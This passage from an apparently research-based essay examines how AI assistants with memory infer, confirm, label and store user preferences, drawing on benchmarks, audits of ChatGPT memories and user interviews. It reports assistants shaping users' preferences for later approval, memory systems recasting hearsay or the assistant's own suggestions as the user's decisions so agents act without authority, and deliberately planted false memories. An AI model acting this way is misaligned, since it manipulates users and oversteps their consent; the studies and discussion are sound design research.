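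| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves his preferences to develop as they would have without it | May allow little beyond doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the next moment only | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one "correct" version of him | Someone has to decide which version is correct |
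| ParetoUD | Every version's: each must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often leaves only doing nothing |

Their examples are deliberately simple and assume the system has full information about every version of the person's preferences. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because even with that information no aim works well in every case. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a similar loop across whole populations, in which language models learn from people's preferences while the models' output influences those preferences.

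Applying this to an assistant with memory requires assuming that the assistant can change what the user wants and that she would have reason to object to the change. The second assumption often fails, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots in the hope of being changed. Showing that the assistant has an *incentive* to change her also requires assuming that someone trains or selects it for her later approval. An assistant gets no such incentive from merely reading notes about her, although it could still influence her by accident.

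Confirmation only partly solves this. If the assistant asks after three deletions, it has hardly influenced her taste yet, but after a year of plain letters she may sincerely confirm a preference it gave her. A confirmed rule that never expires has the opposite problem, the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues find with initial reward. Asking again later may not help, because someone whose preferences have been locked in may say she wants to keep them. The argument therefore supports asking early and occasionally showing her the alternative.

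### When asking is worth the interruption

Suppose an assistant's guess about a user's preference has probability *p* of being right. Each use of the guess benefits her by *b* if it is right and harms her by *c* if it is wrong. The assistant will use the guess *n* times, and asking about it once inconveniences her by *q*. If the assistant stores the guess without asking, her expected net benefit is *n*(*pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*). If it asks, she accepts a right guess and rejects a wrong one, so her expected net benefit is *npb* − *q*.

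If, for illustration, *p* = 0.8, *b* = 1, *c* = 2 and *q* = 3, each silent use is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average.

| Situation | Without asking | Asking once |
|---|---|---|
| Used once | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| Used 50 times | 20 | 37 |
| Used 50 times, but a mistake costs only 0.05 | 39.5 | 37 |
| Used 50 times, but she notices and fixes a wrong guess after five uses | 38 | 37 |

Asking is better when *n*(1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *q*. The gain *b* drops out because a right guess brings the same benefit whether or not the assistant asks first. With the original numbers, asking is better from the eighth use onwards. If the harm from a mistake is only 0.05, asking isn't better until after 300 uses, so an assistant that asked permission to prefer "10 May" to "May 10" would be wasting the user's time.

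The last row shows that if she would notice a wrong guess within seven uses and could correct it without any effort, storing the guess without asking would work slightly better than asking. The case for asking is therefore much stronger for changes she can't easily notice, such as what the assistant leaves out of a summary.

The assistant rarely knows *n* in advance, but it can act on its guess at first and ask if the situation keeps recurring. If it guesses for three letters and then asks, the expected result over fifty letters is 35.8, slightly below the 37 from asking at once, and it never bothers her about preferences that come up only once or twice. The strong form recommends roughly this approach.

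The calculation treats every mistake as equally bad, although one tactless letter to a bereaved client could do more harm than fifty untidy ones. It assumes that her taste stays the same, that her answer is always correct, and that the assistant learns nothing from a "no" except to drop the guess. It also treats every question as an equal burden, although the tenth in a week is probably more annoying than the first.

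### How existing designs hold guesses back

Qwen-Audio-Agent, a voice assistant that Alibaba released in September 2026, follows the weak form. According to the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026), the assistant puts the user's current request above any stored preference and explicit preferences above inferred ones. An optional learning process adds an inferred preference only when consistent evidence supports it across sessions. If the user rejects a preference, the system can't add it again automatically. It also checks that a slow background update doesn't overwrite a correction the user made in the meantime.

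The rule about rejected preferences is important because the evidence behind a rejected guess stays in the user's history. Without the rule, the assistant could reach the same conclusion the following night. The user would have to reject it each time, and if she missed it once, the assistant would save the preference. However, the report doesn't define "consistent evidence", and its experiments measure how well the assistant completes tasks in a car, so they don't show whether these rules produce better preferences.

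OpenClaw, a personal agent, tests candidates more elaborately. Its documentation describes a nightly process called dreaming, a name OpenAI also uses for its own process. OpenClaw's process first collects candidate entries without changing long-term memory. It then scores them and promotes only those that pass thresholds for total score, number of recalls and number of distinct queries that recalled them. Users can also promote entries by hand with a command, for which OpenClaw's reference lists default thresholds of a 0.75 score, three recalls and two distinct queries. The command only previews the changes unless the user tells it to apply them.

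OpenClaw also removes recalled memories from transcripts before it learns from them, which stops it from treating its own notes as new information. This guards directly against the self-confirming loop, but only partly, because the transcript still contains the agent's answer, which the memory influenced, and the user's reaction to it. The scoring also depends mostly on how relevant, frequent and recent an entry is, so an entry can score well without the user ever having agreed with it. A wrong guess about her letters probably would, since she writes letters every week.

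OpenClaw keeps a file of user preferences, and its *User model* recommends writing each observed preference as an order, such as "Prefer concise progress updates". Each entry has a date and a status, but the status can only be "active" or "superseded", so there is no way to mark an entry as a guess. This makes it hard for the agent to know which entries it should still ask about.

Other designs let memories expire. GitHub's Copilot stores "implied or stated" personal preferences and deletes any that go unused for 28 days, although the timer may reset whenever Copilot validates and uses one. Copilot validates a fact about a project by checking the code that supports it. A personal preference has no such code, so Copilot "uses its best judgment" about whether it still applies. Expiry therefore removes unused guesses, which do little harm anyway, but may keep a wrong one that Copilot uses every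 day.

*Metadata-Annotated Preference Memory Architecture for Recommendation Systems* (2026) proposes a better kind of date, a "challenge date", when the system deliberately shows the user something that tests the limits of a preference. Her response determines how long the system waits before the next test. The assistant could, for example, write a memo with bullets in a month, then another after two months if she deletes them. The paper doesn't test this proposal experimentally, but these tests would restore the evidence that the assistant loses when it stops using bullets.

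A few products directly ask users to confirm what the system has inferred. The vendor with the "last reinforced" date keeps a guess out of the assistant's prompt until the system has observed it at least twice, and gives the user buttons to confirm or dismiss it. *Giving an AI Agent Persistent Memory Without Making It Creepy*, a developer's account of a cooking app called Simmr, describes three levels of trust: inferred, stated by the user, and confirmed by the user on a settings page. When memory is full, the app discards the least trusted entries first. The agent can't delete a confirmed entry, even if the user asks it to in chat, so she has to delete it on the settings page.

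Simmr's developer found that the agent inferred preferences far too readily. If someone asked for a Thai recipe, it recorded that they liked Thai food, and after three conversations users had about a dozen such entries, most of them noise. The developer then told the agent to save only explicit first-person statements, such as "I love garlic" but not "Make me something with garlic". This is one small product, but it suggests that confirmation buttons don't fix a system that makes too many poor guesses, because someone still has to sort through them.

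### Too many questions and too many yeses

Confirming inferred preferences can become a chore. If each question is a burden of 3, ten questions come to 30, before counting the user's growing irritation. Designers can reduce this burden by listing the inferred preferences on a page for her to review when she likes, but few people visit such pages. Defenders of the view can reply that an unconfirmed guess can lapse. The user then loses a convenience she never asked for, and the assistant can guess again next time.

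A bigger worry is that people may say yes without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of the coding agent's requests for permission to act. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't show how often people approve a bad one. But if a user did approve 97 percent of wrong guesses, asking would yield 17.6 in the fifty-use example, which is worse than the 20 from storing silently. The question would take her time and leave almost all the mistakes in place. In that example, asking is better than storing silently only if she approves fewer than 85 percent of wrong guesses.

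A careless yes also causes harm that the arithmetic leaves out. It gives the assistant what looks like her own instruction, which a system like Simmr's would protect from deletion, whereas a silent guess would have remained easy to replace.

However, the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them. They apparently do read when the question is about something substantial, which suggests that an assistant should ask rarely and state the consequences plainly. She could easily say yes to "Save this preference?" without thinking, but "From now on I'll write all your client letters without bullets, including fee schedules" gives her something to disagree with.

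New users are a harder case, because they have confirmed nothing and the assistant knows least about them. Under the strong form, the assistant would keep using its defaults or making fresh guesses for weeks. It can ask a question before it acts, as PAHF does, but a new user who has to answer five questions before getting help with her first letter may not use the assistant again. Under the weak form, the assistant learns sooner from people who use it a lot. Neither form offers occasional users much, and people who favour inference reasonably argue that a decent guess would serve them better.

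### Where interpreting ends and inferring begins

The rule works only if an assistant can distinguish what a user said from what the assistant inferred, and often it can. *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of agents' long-term memory, tells its labellers to record "from now on default to answering me in Chinese" as a lasting requirement on the agent and "I prefer conclusions first, then the details" as a user preference. It tells them not to store passing facts, such as the price of a flight.

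But many remarks fall in between. In an example from *Agentic Memory* (2026), a user who has changed her study sessions from 60 to 120 minutes says that she has been using the longer ones consistently and that they are "perfect for my learning style". The agent concludes that she has confirmed a permanent preference, and replaces the old entry with one that no longer mentions 60 minutes. She said that the longer sessions suit her, but not that the change was permanent. If she goes back to shorter sessions during exams, the agent will have no record that she ever used them.

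If an assistant had to get confirmation for every interpretation, it could hardly store anything, because even "no bullet points" needs interpreting. A defender of the view can answer that some cases are clear even if the line between statement and inference is vague. The assistant can store what the user's words cover, such as that 120-minute sessions suit her at present, and treat the rest as a guess. If a user asks for no bullet points in "this letter" and the assistant extends that to "all client letters", it should ask about the extension.

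*HabitusMem* (2026) avoids the boundary by storing everything as beliefs, each with a claim, evidence, scope and status. The agent then chooses the action with the lowest expected loss given those beliefs. In the paper's main example, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. An agent that reasons this way can choose another brand without asking her to confirm that she dislikes Penfolds, because there are plenty of other wines and a mistake would do her little harm.

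This seems right for wine, and it fits the comparison of expected losses, which also favours acting without asking when mistakes do little harm. It works less well where the user's permission matters as well as her taste, because a low expected loss doesn't authorise the assistant to cancel her subscription. It also requires the claim to keep its evidence and status when the system rewrites its memories.

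## Whether memory keeps track of who said what, and how firmly

Suppose an assistant's memory contains the sentence "The user wants client letters without bullet points". The user may have typed that as an instruction, or the assistant may have inferred it from three letters she edited. The assistant may also have proposed the rule in a conversation where she changed the subject. Or she may have said "maybe we should drop the bullets" and then forgotten it.

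An assistant that has only the sentence cannot follow any of the four views. To put explicit instructions first, it must know whether she gave one. To learn properly from her edits, it must know that she made them all in client letters. If it revises its guesses as she reacts, it must know that the sentence was a guess and how much evidence supported it. If it needs her approval to keep a preference, it must know whether she gave it.

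A sentence stored in memory can leave out who made a claim ("the assistant suggested") or how unsure the user was about it ("maybe"). Several researchers measured these omissions in 2026, mostly with invented or adapted conversations.

### When someone else's claim becomes the user's

In August 2026, *When Memory Becomes Authority* introduced AuthMem-Bench, a test of whether memory keeps the source of a claim. It contains 350 pairs of conversations, seven made from each of 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and phone companies. In one version of each pair, the user makes a claim, for example about her home city. In the other, someone else makes the same claim and the user never adopts it. The two versions are otherwise identical. A model turns each version into a short list of memories, and a second model judges whether the list still shows where the claim came from.

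The researchers count it as an "upgrade" when the memory drops the source of a claim and presents the claim as the user's own or as settled fact. They call the underlying failure "authority collapse" because the memory now seems to permit things that its source could not.

The study tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, five of them adapted from products such as Mem0 and LangMem, with each of seven models. Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations, and the other stored no outside claims. On average, the systems upgraded 17.8 percent of outside claims, kept 8.2 percent with their source and left out 74.0 percent. When a system did store an outside claim, it lost the source about two thirds of the time, so the 17.8 percent figure understates the problem.

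This table shows the seven kinds of upgrade.

| What the conversation contained | What it became in memory | Upgraded, % of all cases | Upgraded, % of stored cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party's report about the user | A fact about the user | 39.1 | 71.5 |
| A procedure from an outside source | The user's standing rule | 34.2 | 85.5 |
| A claim nobody had endorsed | An established fact | 16.6 | 77.6 |
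| Evidence partly from the user, partly from a tool | An unqualified fact or rule | 16.0 | 83.1 |
| The assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 13.0 | 47.4 |
| A suggestion from an outside source | The user's preference | 3.3 | 20.7 |
| An option that a tool reported | The user's intention or decision | 2.4 | 70.2 |

The cases that matter most for lasting adaptation are those where the assistant proposed a lasting choice and the user neither accepted nor repeated it. Suppose the assistant offers to drop bullets from all client letters, and the user replies with a question about fees. If the system stores the offer at all, these figures suggest a nearly even chance that it records the offer as her decision. That would defeat the purpose of having the assistant ask before it keeps a preference, because a question she ignored would count as a yes. The figures also fit the earlier experiment,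 in which LangMem made little distinction between a proposal that users had not taken up and one they had implicitly accepted.

Outside suggestions rarely became preferences, because the models left out most of them and usually kept the source of those they stored. This is encouraging, but a stranger's suggestion is a fairly easy case. None of the seven kinds covers an inference from the user's behaviour. If an assistant infers from three edits that a user dislikes lists, nobody has said so, so there is no speaker to lose track of. AuthMem-Bench shows that memory often loses a source that was clear in the conversation, but it doesn't measure how often a guess ends up looking like something the user said.

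*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) describes a program that compares each stored memory with the text it came from. In a set of memories that Kwon labelled by hand, 27 of the 29 bad ones contained something that the model that wrote them had made up or inferred. A model-based check designed to catch such additions found only 8 of the 27. The set is small, but it suggests that unsupported additions may be a bigger problem than lost sources.

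### Telling the writer to keep the source

The easiest remedy is to ask the model that writes the memories to record who said what. Models can avoid the problem by storing nothing, so to test this remedy, AuthMem-Bench marked the claim in each conversation and required the model to store it. With the simplest writing instructions, this requirement raised the share of outside claims that were stored from 25.3 to 83.5 percent, but it also raised the share that were upgraded from 21.6 to 55.8 percent.

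The researchers then told the models to preserve the difference between what the user had decided, what the assistant had suggested, what a tool or third party had reported, and what remained uncertain. Upgrades fell to 9.9 percent, and the models kept about as many claims as before.

The benefit of telling models to keep sources varied. The share of claims upgraded fell from 54.6 percent to 29.7 for GPT-5.4 mini and from 56.3 percent to 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that the main weakness lies in the underlying model, but the Gemini result suggests otherwise. Gemini had the highest average upgrade rate under the ordinary instructions, yet it could evidently keep track of sources when told to. Most of the ordinary instructions didn't tell it to, and one set told it to leave them out.

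### What an agent does when it can't see the source

Forgetting who made a claim does no harm if the agent would have behaved the same way regardless. To test whether it changes behavior, the researchers gave seven models a single memory and a later task missing one detail that only the memory could supply. The agent should have used the claim if it came from the user, and otherwise asked or declined.

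| What the agent saw | Used the claim without authority (%) | Used the claim with authority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3 | 49.4 |
| The claim and a general warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2 | 26.1 |
| The claim with its source named in the sentence | 40.5 | 53.6 |
| The claim with an authority label | 5.8 | 53.9 |
| The claim with its source named and an authority label | 2.7 | 53.9 |

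A good remedy should lower the first figure without lowering the second. The general warning roughly halved both, so it made the agents less willing to act but did not help them tell the two situations apart. The labels did help them do this. Each memory was marked "authorized", "attested" or "unendorsed", and the agent's instructions explained what each label allowed.

Naming the source in the sentence helped much less than a label did, especially with the assistant's own suggestions. Agents acted on 68.0 percent of those suggestions when they saw only the claim, 62.6 percent when the sentence attributed it to the assistant, and 17.7 percent when it had a label. So even if a note about the letters began "the assistant suggested", a later agent might well treat the suggestion as settled.

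Finally, the researchers tested the whole process, from conversation to action. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories, Qwen3.7-Max traced each one to the message that best supported it, and ordinary code turned the speaker's role into a label. Gemini then acted on the labelled memories. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 to 0.0 percent, while success on authorised tasks barely changed, from 39.7 to 40.0 percent. The zero is from one run based on 50 original conversations, and the researchers' 95 percent interval extends to 7.1 percent. Success stayed low partly because Gemini had left out more than a quarter of the claims users made, which labelling couldn't restore.

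A label based on the speaker's role would also struggle with inferred preferences. Suppose a user writes "no bullet points in this letter" and the assistant infers that she dislikes lists. Her request doesn't establish the broader claim, but the labelling model has to choose some message as the source, and hers is the nearest. If it chose hers, the guess would carry the same authority as something she had said. An assistant that learns from edits would therefore need a separate label for inferences, along with a note of the evidence behind them.

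### How a passing remark becomes a fact

In *Manufactured Confidence* (June 2026), Kwon set up an agent that decides who may use a company's resources. The agent's memory wrongly described an employee, Alice, as an administrator, and Kwon varied how firmly this claim was worded. The table gives the range across five models.

| Wording in memory | Requests wrongly granted (%) |
|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 81 |
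| The same claim, attributed to a user | 47 to 81 |
| Alice is "reportedly" an admin | 68 to 81 |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0 to 40 |
| Alice's role was recorded but never verified | 0 to 1 |

The 81 percent covers every request that the false clearance seemed to allow but her real clearance did not. The models responded far more to how confident the sentence sounded than to where it came from. Attributing the sentence to a user made a clear difference to only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The word "reportedly" had almost no effect, although a careful reader would take it as a warning.

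Kwon also found that memory systems produce such confident sentences themselves. Given five casual remarks about Alice's promotion, both Mem0 and LangMem stored each one as a plain fact. Kwon calls the remarks hedged, but none contains a word such as "probably" or "apparently". The systems left out the speaker and the casual setting rather than a hedge.

Kwon's test of a third system, Zep, gives better evidence about hedges. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact in 12 attempts, but it turned rumours into flat facts in 11 of 12. In *FACTWASH*, Kwon's program flagged 5 of 8 memories that Mem0 had written from hedged hearsay. The same paper reports a failure rate of 55 percent for conversational hearsay and 7 percent for business email. The rate for preferences therefore depends on how people talk to assistants about what they like, which none of these tests measured.

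A remark can also be true when the user makes it and false by the time the assistant relies on it. In another experiment in *Manufactured Confidence*, a user mentioned Alice's promotion, and she later lost the role, but this was never recorded in the memory system. The agent then wrongly granted 69 percent of requests with Mem0 and 75 percent with LangMem. When the correction came up in the same conversation, both systems updated the memory and the agent granted none. The programmer's old rule about explaining every line of code could become outdated in the same way. People can also plant false memories deliberately, and better record-keeping alone will not prevent this.

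Kwon tried several remedies. Adding an "unverified" tag to Mem0's version of the claim reduced wrong grants from 72 percent to between 28 and 52 percent, depending on the model. Telling the models not to trust the memory eliminated wrong grants in the access task. But when Kwon repeated that test with a correct memory, all five models passed every request on for review instead of deciding it. A letter-writing assistant with such an instruction would ask about bullets every time, even when the user had already told it what she wanted.

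A second source worked much better, and the three models tested made every decision correctly when the agent could check a reliable staff directory. No directory lists a user's preferences, so the nearest equivalents are the original conversation and the user herself. The result supports keeping the message each memory came from, so that the assistant can reread it, and having the assistant ask her before it relies on a single note for anything important.

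The remaining remedy was to tell the writing model never to turn a tentative claim into a settled one. This cut wrong grants on hedged remarks from 45 to 10 percent, and the agent still acted normally on confident remarks.

All of this evidence comes from small, constructed scenarios with a few dozen decisions per model, nearly all about access or budgets. Some of the models were already old at the time of the study. GPT-5.4, one of the newer models Kwon tested, acted on hearsay only 5 percent of the time, so better models may learn to detect weak wording, but only if the memory still contains it.

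### Whether labels survive shortening

Memory systems repeatedly shorten what they store, and words such as "unconfirmed" are easy to cut. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether a note's layout affects what survives shortening, using 60 claims, each written in two forms with the same content. In the letters example, one form would be "Client letters should have no bullets (per three edits; unconfirmed)". The other would put the claim on one line, "SOURCE: three edits" on the next and "CERTAINTY: unconfirmed" on a third.

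A model then had to compress each note, along with seven unrelated ones, into a total of 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. A model that was not told which form the note had taken judged whether the claim was still present and still qualified. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved the qualification in 30.3 percent of the labelled notes and 14.4 percent of the bracketed ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56.1 and 40.8 percent. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims, published a prediction and repeated the test on Haiku, which again did better with labels, by 15.6 percentage points.

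In further versions of the notes, adding labels helped on both models, but adding length didn't help on either. Full sentences stating the source and certainty ("This came from three edits. It is unconfirmed.") weren't detectably better or worse than labels, although the test was too imprecise to show that the two work equally well. So the safest advice is to state the source and certainty plainly, without brackets.

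Labels have a practical advantage over sentences because a simple program can check whether a label is still there. People express doubt in too many ways for a word list to catch them all. The lists in *FACTWASH* missed about a third of hedges and half of attributions.

The labelled form did worst when sources disagreed, because it could record only one. Users often give conflicting evidence about their preferences, like the earlier user who asks for short emails and then adds two friendly sentences to each. A single source line can't represent both her instruction and her edits without merging them again.

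The experiment also compressed the notes unusually heavily. The benefit was small when the notes had more room, so labels may make little difference to what survives in a summary as long as Codex's until it starts to fill up. Both models came from one company, and Kwon wrote all the claims. The experiment also didn't test whether an agent would act on a label that survived.

### Why the results on labels seem to conflict

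Labels almost eliminated unauthorised actions in AuthMem-Bench, but Kwon's "unverified" tag often failed, probably mainly because the AuthMem-Bench agents had a rule for each label. For example, they could not use an unendorsed memory to settle a detail of a protected action without the user's confirmation. Kwon's tag marked a claim as doubtful but left the agent to decide what to do about it.

Kwon's distrust instruction did include a rule, but it applied to every memory, so the agent couldn't tell good ones from bad. In a similar AuthMem-Bench condition, every memory was labelled "unendorsed", and both authorised and unauthorised actions fell to 5.1 percent. The two papers therefore agree more than they first appear to. A label seems to help when it distinguishes one memory from another and the agent knows what the distinction permits. However, neither paper tested the AuthMem-Bench labels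 without their rules, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the labels and how much from the rules. Even with both, GPT-5.4 mini acted without authority 33.1 percent of the time when the sentence itself didn't name the source.

*HabitusMem* found a much smaller benefit. Its evidence, scope and status fields improved accuracy on questions about users' preferences by 1.3 points with one model and 1.9 with another, compared with the same system writing plain text. But those questions measure how well an answer suits the user, not whether the assistant had permission to act, which is where AuthMem-Bench found the large effect.

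The HabitusMem system also shows how a label can be wrong from the start. In its training examples, active preferences are recorded with "user statement" as the evidence and "always" as the scope. Yet the users in that dataset reveal most of their preferences only in passing, so the model may learn to label its own inferences as things the user said, and to apply them everywhere. Kwon points out that a rumour labelled as an assertion is worse than one that has lost its label. The same applies here, because an assistant that finds no label might at least ask the user.

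Labels can also disappear when a system merges memories. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a working system whose merging step kept only the details on a fixed list and silently dropped the rest, including the number of observations supporting each memory. Its developers now run an automatic test to check that merging preserves this count. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) lists Mem0 as losing provenance when it updates a memory and Memobase as deleting its sources, though the paper promotes a rival system.

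Even if merging loses no information, a note that combines the user's instruction with the assistant's guess still needs a label. If it gets the less cautious label, the guess becomes an instruction. AuthMem-Bench tested giving every memory the most cautious label found anywhere in the conversation, and the agent completed none of the authorised tasks. It would be better to keep the two apart, as in "she asked for no bullets in one letter" and "she deleted them from three others". *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach by storing raw evidence separately from the claims it supports. Its system outperformed existing ones on two tests of long-term memory, especially on questions that required tracking sources.

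How carefully an assistant needs to track who said what, and how firmly, depends on what it does with the memory. If the memory only affects the layout of a letter, it is probably enough to tell the model that writes the memory to keep the user's words, where she used them and any doubt she expressed. If the assistant spends money or changes account settings, there is a much stronger case for labels with explicit rules, stored where the model can't rewrite them, and for a link back to the original message.

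### A test on real memories

None of these experiments shows how often the problem affects ordinary users. Researchers could recruit people who have used an assistant with memory for several months and sample its memories together with the conversations behind them. For each memory, the user and two independent readers would say whether the user had stated the preference, approved it, heard it from someone else or never expressed it. Comparing their answers with the stored text would show how often it presents a guess as something the user said. Researchers have already audited real ChatGPT memories, so collecting such data is possible.

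The second part would test the remedies. The assistant would do users' real tasks with the same memories in four randomly assigned forms: plain text, text that names the source, text with a label, and text with a label and a rule. Users would not know which form the assistant had. They would judge whether they had asked for each use of a memory, were happy to have the assistant guess, or thought it should have checked first. The researchers would compare the two labelled forms to see whether the label works without the rule, and use the users' judgments to see whether either form also stops the assistant from making guesses they like. Since people forget what they told an assistant months ago, the researchers would have to let users reread the original conversations before judging.

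## Whether inferred preferences are accurate, wanted and used in the right place

An inferred preference can be accurate but unwanted, or accurate and wanted but used in the wrong place. For example, an assistant may infer that a user is worried about money because she keeps asking how to cut her bills. Even if it is right, she may not want it to keep a note of her worries. Or she may be glad of the note when she plans a holiday, but not when she asks for help with a poem.

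### What ChatGPT had stored about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from the ChatGPT accounts of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who obtained their chat histories under European data-protection law and donated them. For each memory, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found an explicit request for only 4 percent of the memories, so ChatGPT had apparently created the other 96 percent without being asked. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found almost the same share of unrequested memories, over 95 percent, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

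This figure covers memories that ChatGPT decided to store, even if the user stated the content herself. For example, if a user says "I'm a vegetarian" while asking for a recipe and ChatGPT saves that, the memory counts towards the 96 percent. A keyword search would also miss a request such as "keep that in mind". Both audits cover the memory feature that OpenAI replaced in June 2026. OpenAI says that feature needed a strong cue to save something, but the audits suggest that a cue much weaker than a request was often enough.

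To test whether the memories were faithful, Dash and colleagues measured how many of each memory's words also appeared in what the user had written. The result depended heavily on how much text they compared each memory with.

| Text compared with the memory | Average word overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% |
| That message and the user's earlier ones in the conversation | 63% |
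| The same, plus memories already saved from the conversation | 70% |
| The user's full history, including older memories | 84% |

The paper's headline finding, that 84 percent of memories are grounded in what users said, comes from the last row. The measure in that row is lenient because it counts other memories as support. If ChatGPT wrongly stored "the user dislikes lists" in March, a similar memory in May would score well. Some of the overlap is also accidental, because a longer text contains more words of every kind.

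Their other test is more informative. They asked GPT-4o to judge whether each memory followed from the user's history, and it rated 77 percent as stated or paraphrased, 14 percent as logically inferred, 5 percent as weakly supported and 4 percent as unsupported. Two of the researchers checked 50 of the ratings and mostly agreed with them. Some memories got low ratings only because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. So most of the memories reflected something the user had said, and fairly few were invented outright.

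### Why a grounded memory can still be a wrong preference

GPT-4o judged whether a memory followed from the conversation, but not how long it would stay true or how widely it applied. If the user in the bullet-point example typed "no bullet points in this letter" and ChatGPT stored "the user asked for no bullet points", GPT-4o would probably accept the memory as a fair paraphrase, even though it would be a bad rule for her packing lists.

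In one case from the audit, a participant asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT recorded that he "wants to improve his energy levels by adjusting his diet". The inference was reasonable at the time, but he may have wanted this only for a tiring week. Zaman and Hoque report a more serious version of the problem, in which ChatGPT turned passing symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits.

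A poorly grounded memory can also be true. Another participant wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana". GPT-4o labeled this weakly supported because he might have been choosing music for someone else, but most people who make that request probably do like Nirvana. Only the participant could confirm it, and the researchers did not ask participants whether the stored memories were accurate.

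Dash and colleagues also found psychological information in 52 percent of the memories. They counted wants and goals as psychological, and 73 percent of those memories contained one, so the figure is less alarming than it sounds. But an assistant needs to know a user's wants and goals to adapt to her, and they are easy to misjudge. Unlike her name, her wish for a quick answer may not last until the next conversation.

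### Keeping preferences up to date

In *AlpsBench*, Xiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models extract and update memories. A model first drew memories from 2,500 long conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots, and human annotators checked those memories. For the updating test, GPT-5.2 wrote new conversations that each left an old memory alone, added to it or changed it, and people checked these conversations too. The models being tested then had to produce the correct new set of memories.

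The researchers scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the right memories and adds few wrong ones. GPT-5.2 did best at updating memories, with 0.78, although it may have had an advantage because it had written the new conversations. The best score for extracting memories was 0.67. When the researchers compared two human annotators with each other, they got only 0.84 for updating and 0.76 for extraction, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what a conversation reveals about someone.

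Every model had more trouble recovering implied facts than stated ones, and the weaker models recovered almost no implied facts. GPT-4.1 mini recovered 55 percent of the stated facts and 0.3 percent of the implied ones. This matches the earlier finding on PersonaMem-v2 that models struggle to infer preferences people reveal in passing.

Dedicated memory systems built on GPT-4.1 mini found more, but they also stored a lot that the annotators had not approved. EverMemOS found 93 percent of the approved memories, but only 5 percent of what it stored matched one of them, compared with 45 percent for Mem0. Some of the extra entries may have been true but trivial. A user correcting such a store would still have to read through a lot of clutter.

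The memory systems also made it harder for the model to separate fiction from fact. In one kind of test, a middle-aged professional has previously role-played as a student, and the assistant must leave the student's details out of his CV. GPT-4.1 mini passed 26 percent of these tests on its own and between 14 and 22 percent with a memory system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 84 percent without one, so a better model can make a large difference, and models released since the study may do better still.

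### What people accept

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a model could infer about them. They use "memory" more narrowly than most products do, to mean a fact the user supplied, even if the system has reworded it. An inference is a conclusion the user never stated. If Alice asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a system could store her request as a memory, but the conclusion that she gets on badly with her manager would be an inference. By this definition, "User likes Nirvana" is an inference that ChatGPT stored as a memory.

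The participants uploaded their chat histories to a tool that generated inferences and linked each one to the messages it was based on. Each participant chose one inference from each of six categories, such as interests, relationships and goals. The tool then added the inference it labelled most sensitive in each category. The participants rated 215 inferences in all and discussed who should be able to use them.

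The 18 participants rated 77 percent of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. Many were curious, and one compared the tool to a journal. But 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and surprise was a major reason.

| How participants rated the inference | Number | Average comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
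| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

This gives some support to the argument that assistants should tell users what they infer. If people mind an intrusive inference less when they could have expected it, a short notice at the time might prevent some of the discomfort. But the study didn't test notices, and an unwelcome notice could itself be a surprise.

Some accurate inferences were still unwelcome. Of the 166 inferences that participants considered accurate, they thought 23 were not useful for the system to have. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Others objected to accurate inferences about gender identity or unpublished research. Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one of these, the tool had treated a detail in a job advert as a fact about the applicant who pasted it in. In another,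 the participant wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time," because the tool had inferred a habit from a single request.

Participants also cared about who would use an inference. Their average comfort was 3.75 when the AI company used it to improve their conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for them. They were more comfortable with the company using inferences about their interests (4.17) than about their relationships (3.11).

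They mostly wanted control over inferences the system had already made. They asked to correct or withdraw wrong ones, restrict who could use accurate ones, and let some expire when the task was over. They wanted to approve an inference beforehand mainly when it would go to a third party or an outside tool would act on it. Monteiro and colleagues go further and suggest letting users accept or reject each new inference before the system uses it, though they acknowledge that constant review takes effort.

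Other interviews show that people disagree about this. The 18 Chinese users whom Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* wanted a say in what a system stores and ways to edit it later. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, one participant wanted the companion to ask before it used a memory, while another emphasised being able to mark memories as wrong or out of date. So some users support the view that inference alone should not create a lasting preference, but many seem content with a good way to correct mistakes.

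These studies are small, and their participants were mostly young. Monteiro and colleagues' tool also made its own inferences, which may differ from ChatGPT's. More importantly, their participants were judging sentences on a screen. Someone might accept the sentence "you like detailed explanations" but find six months of long answers tiresome.

### True memories in the wrong place

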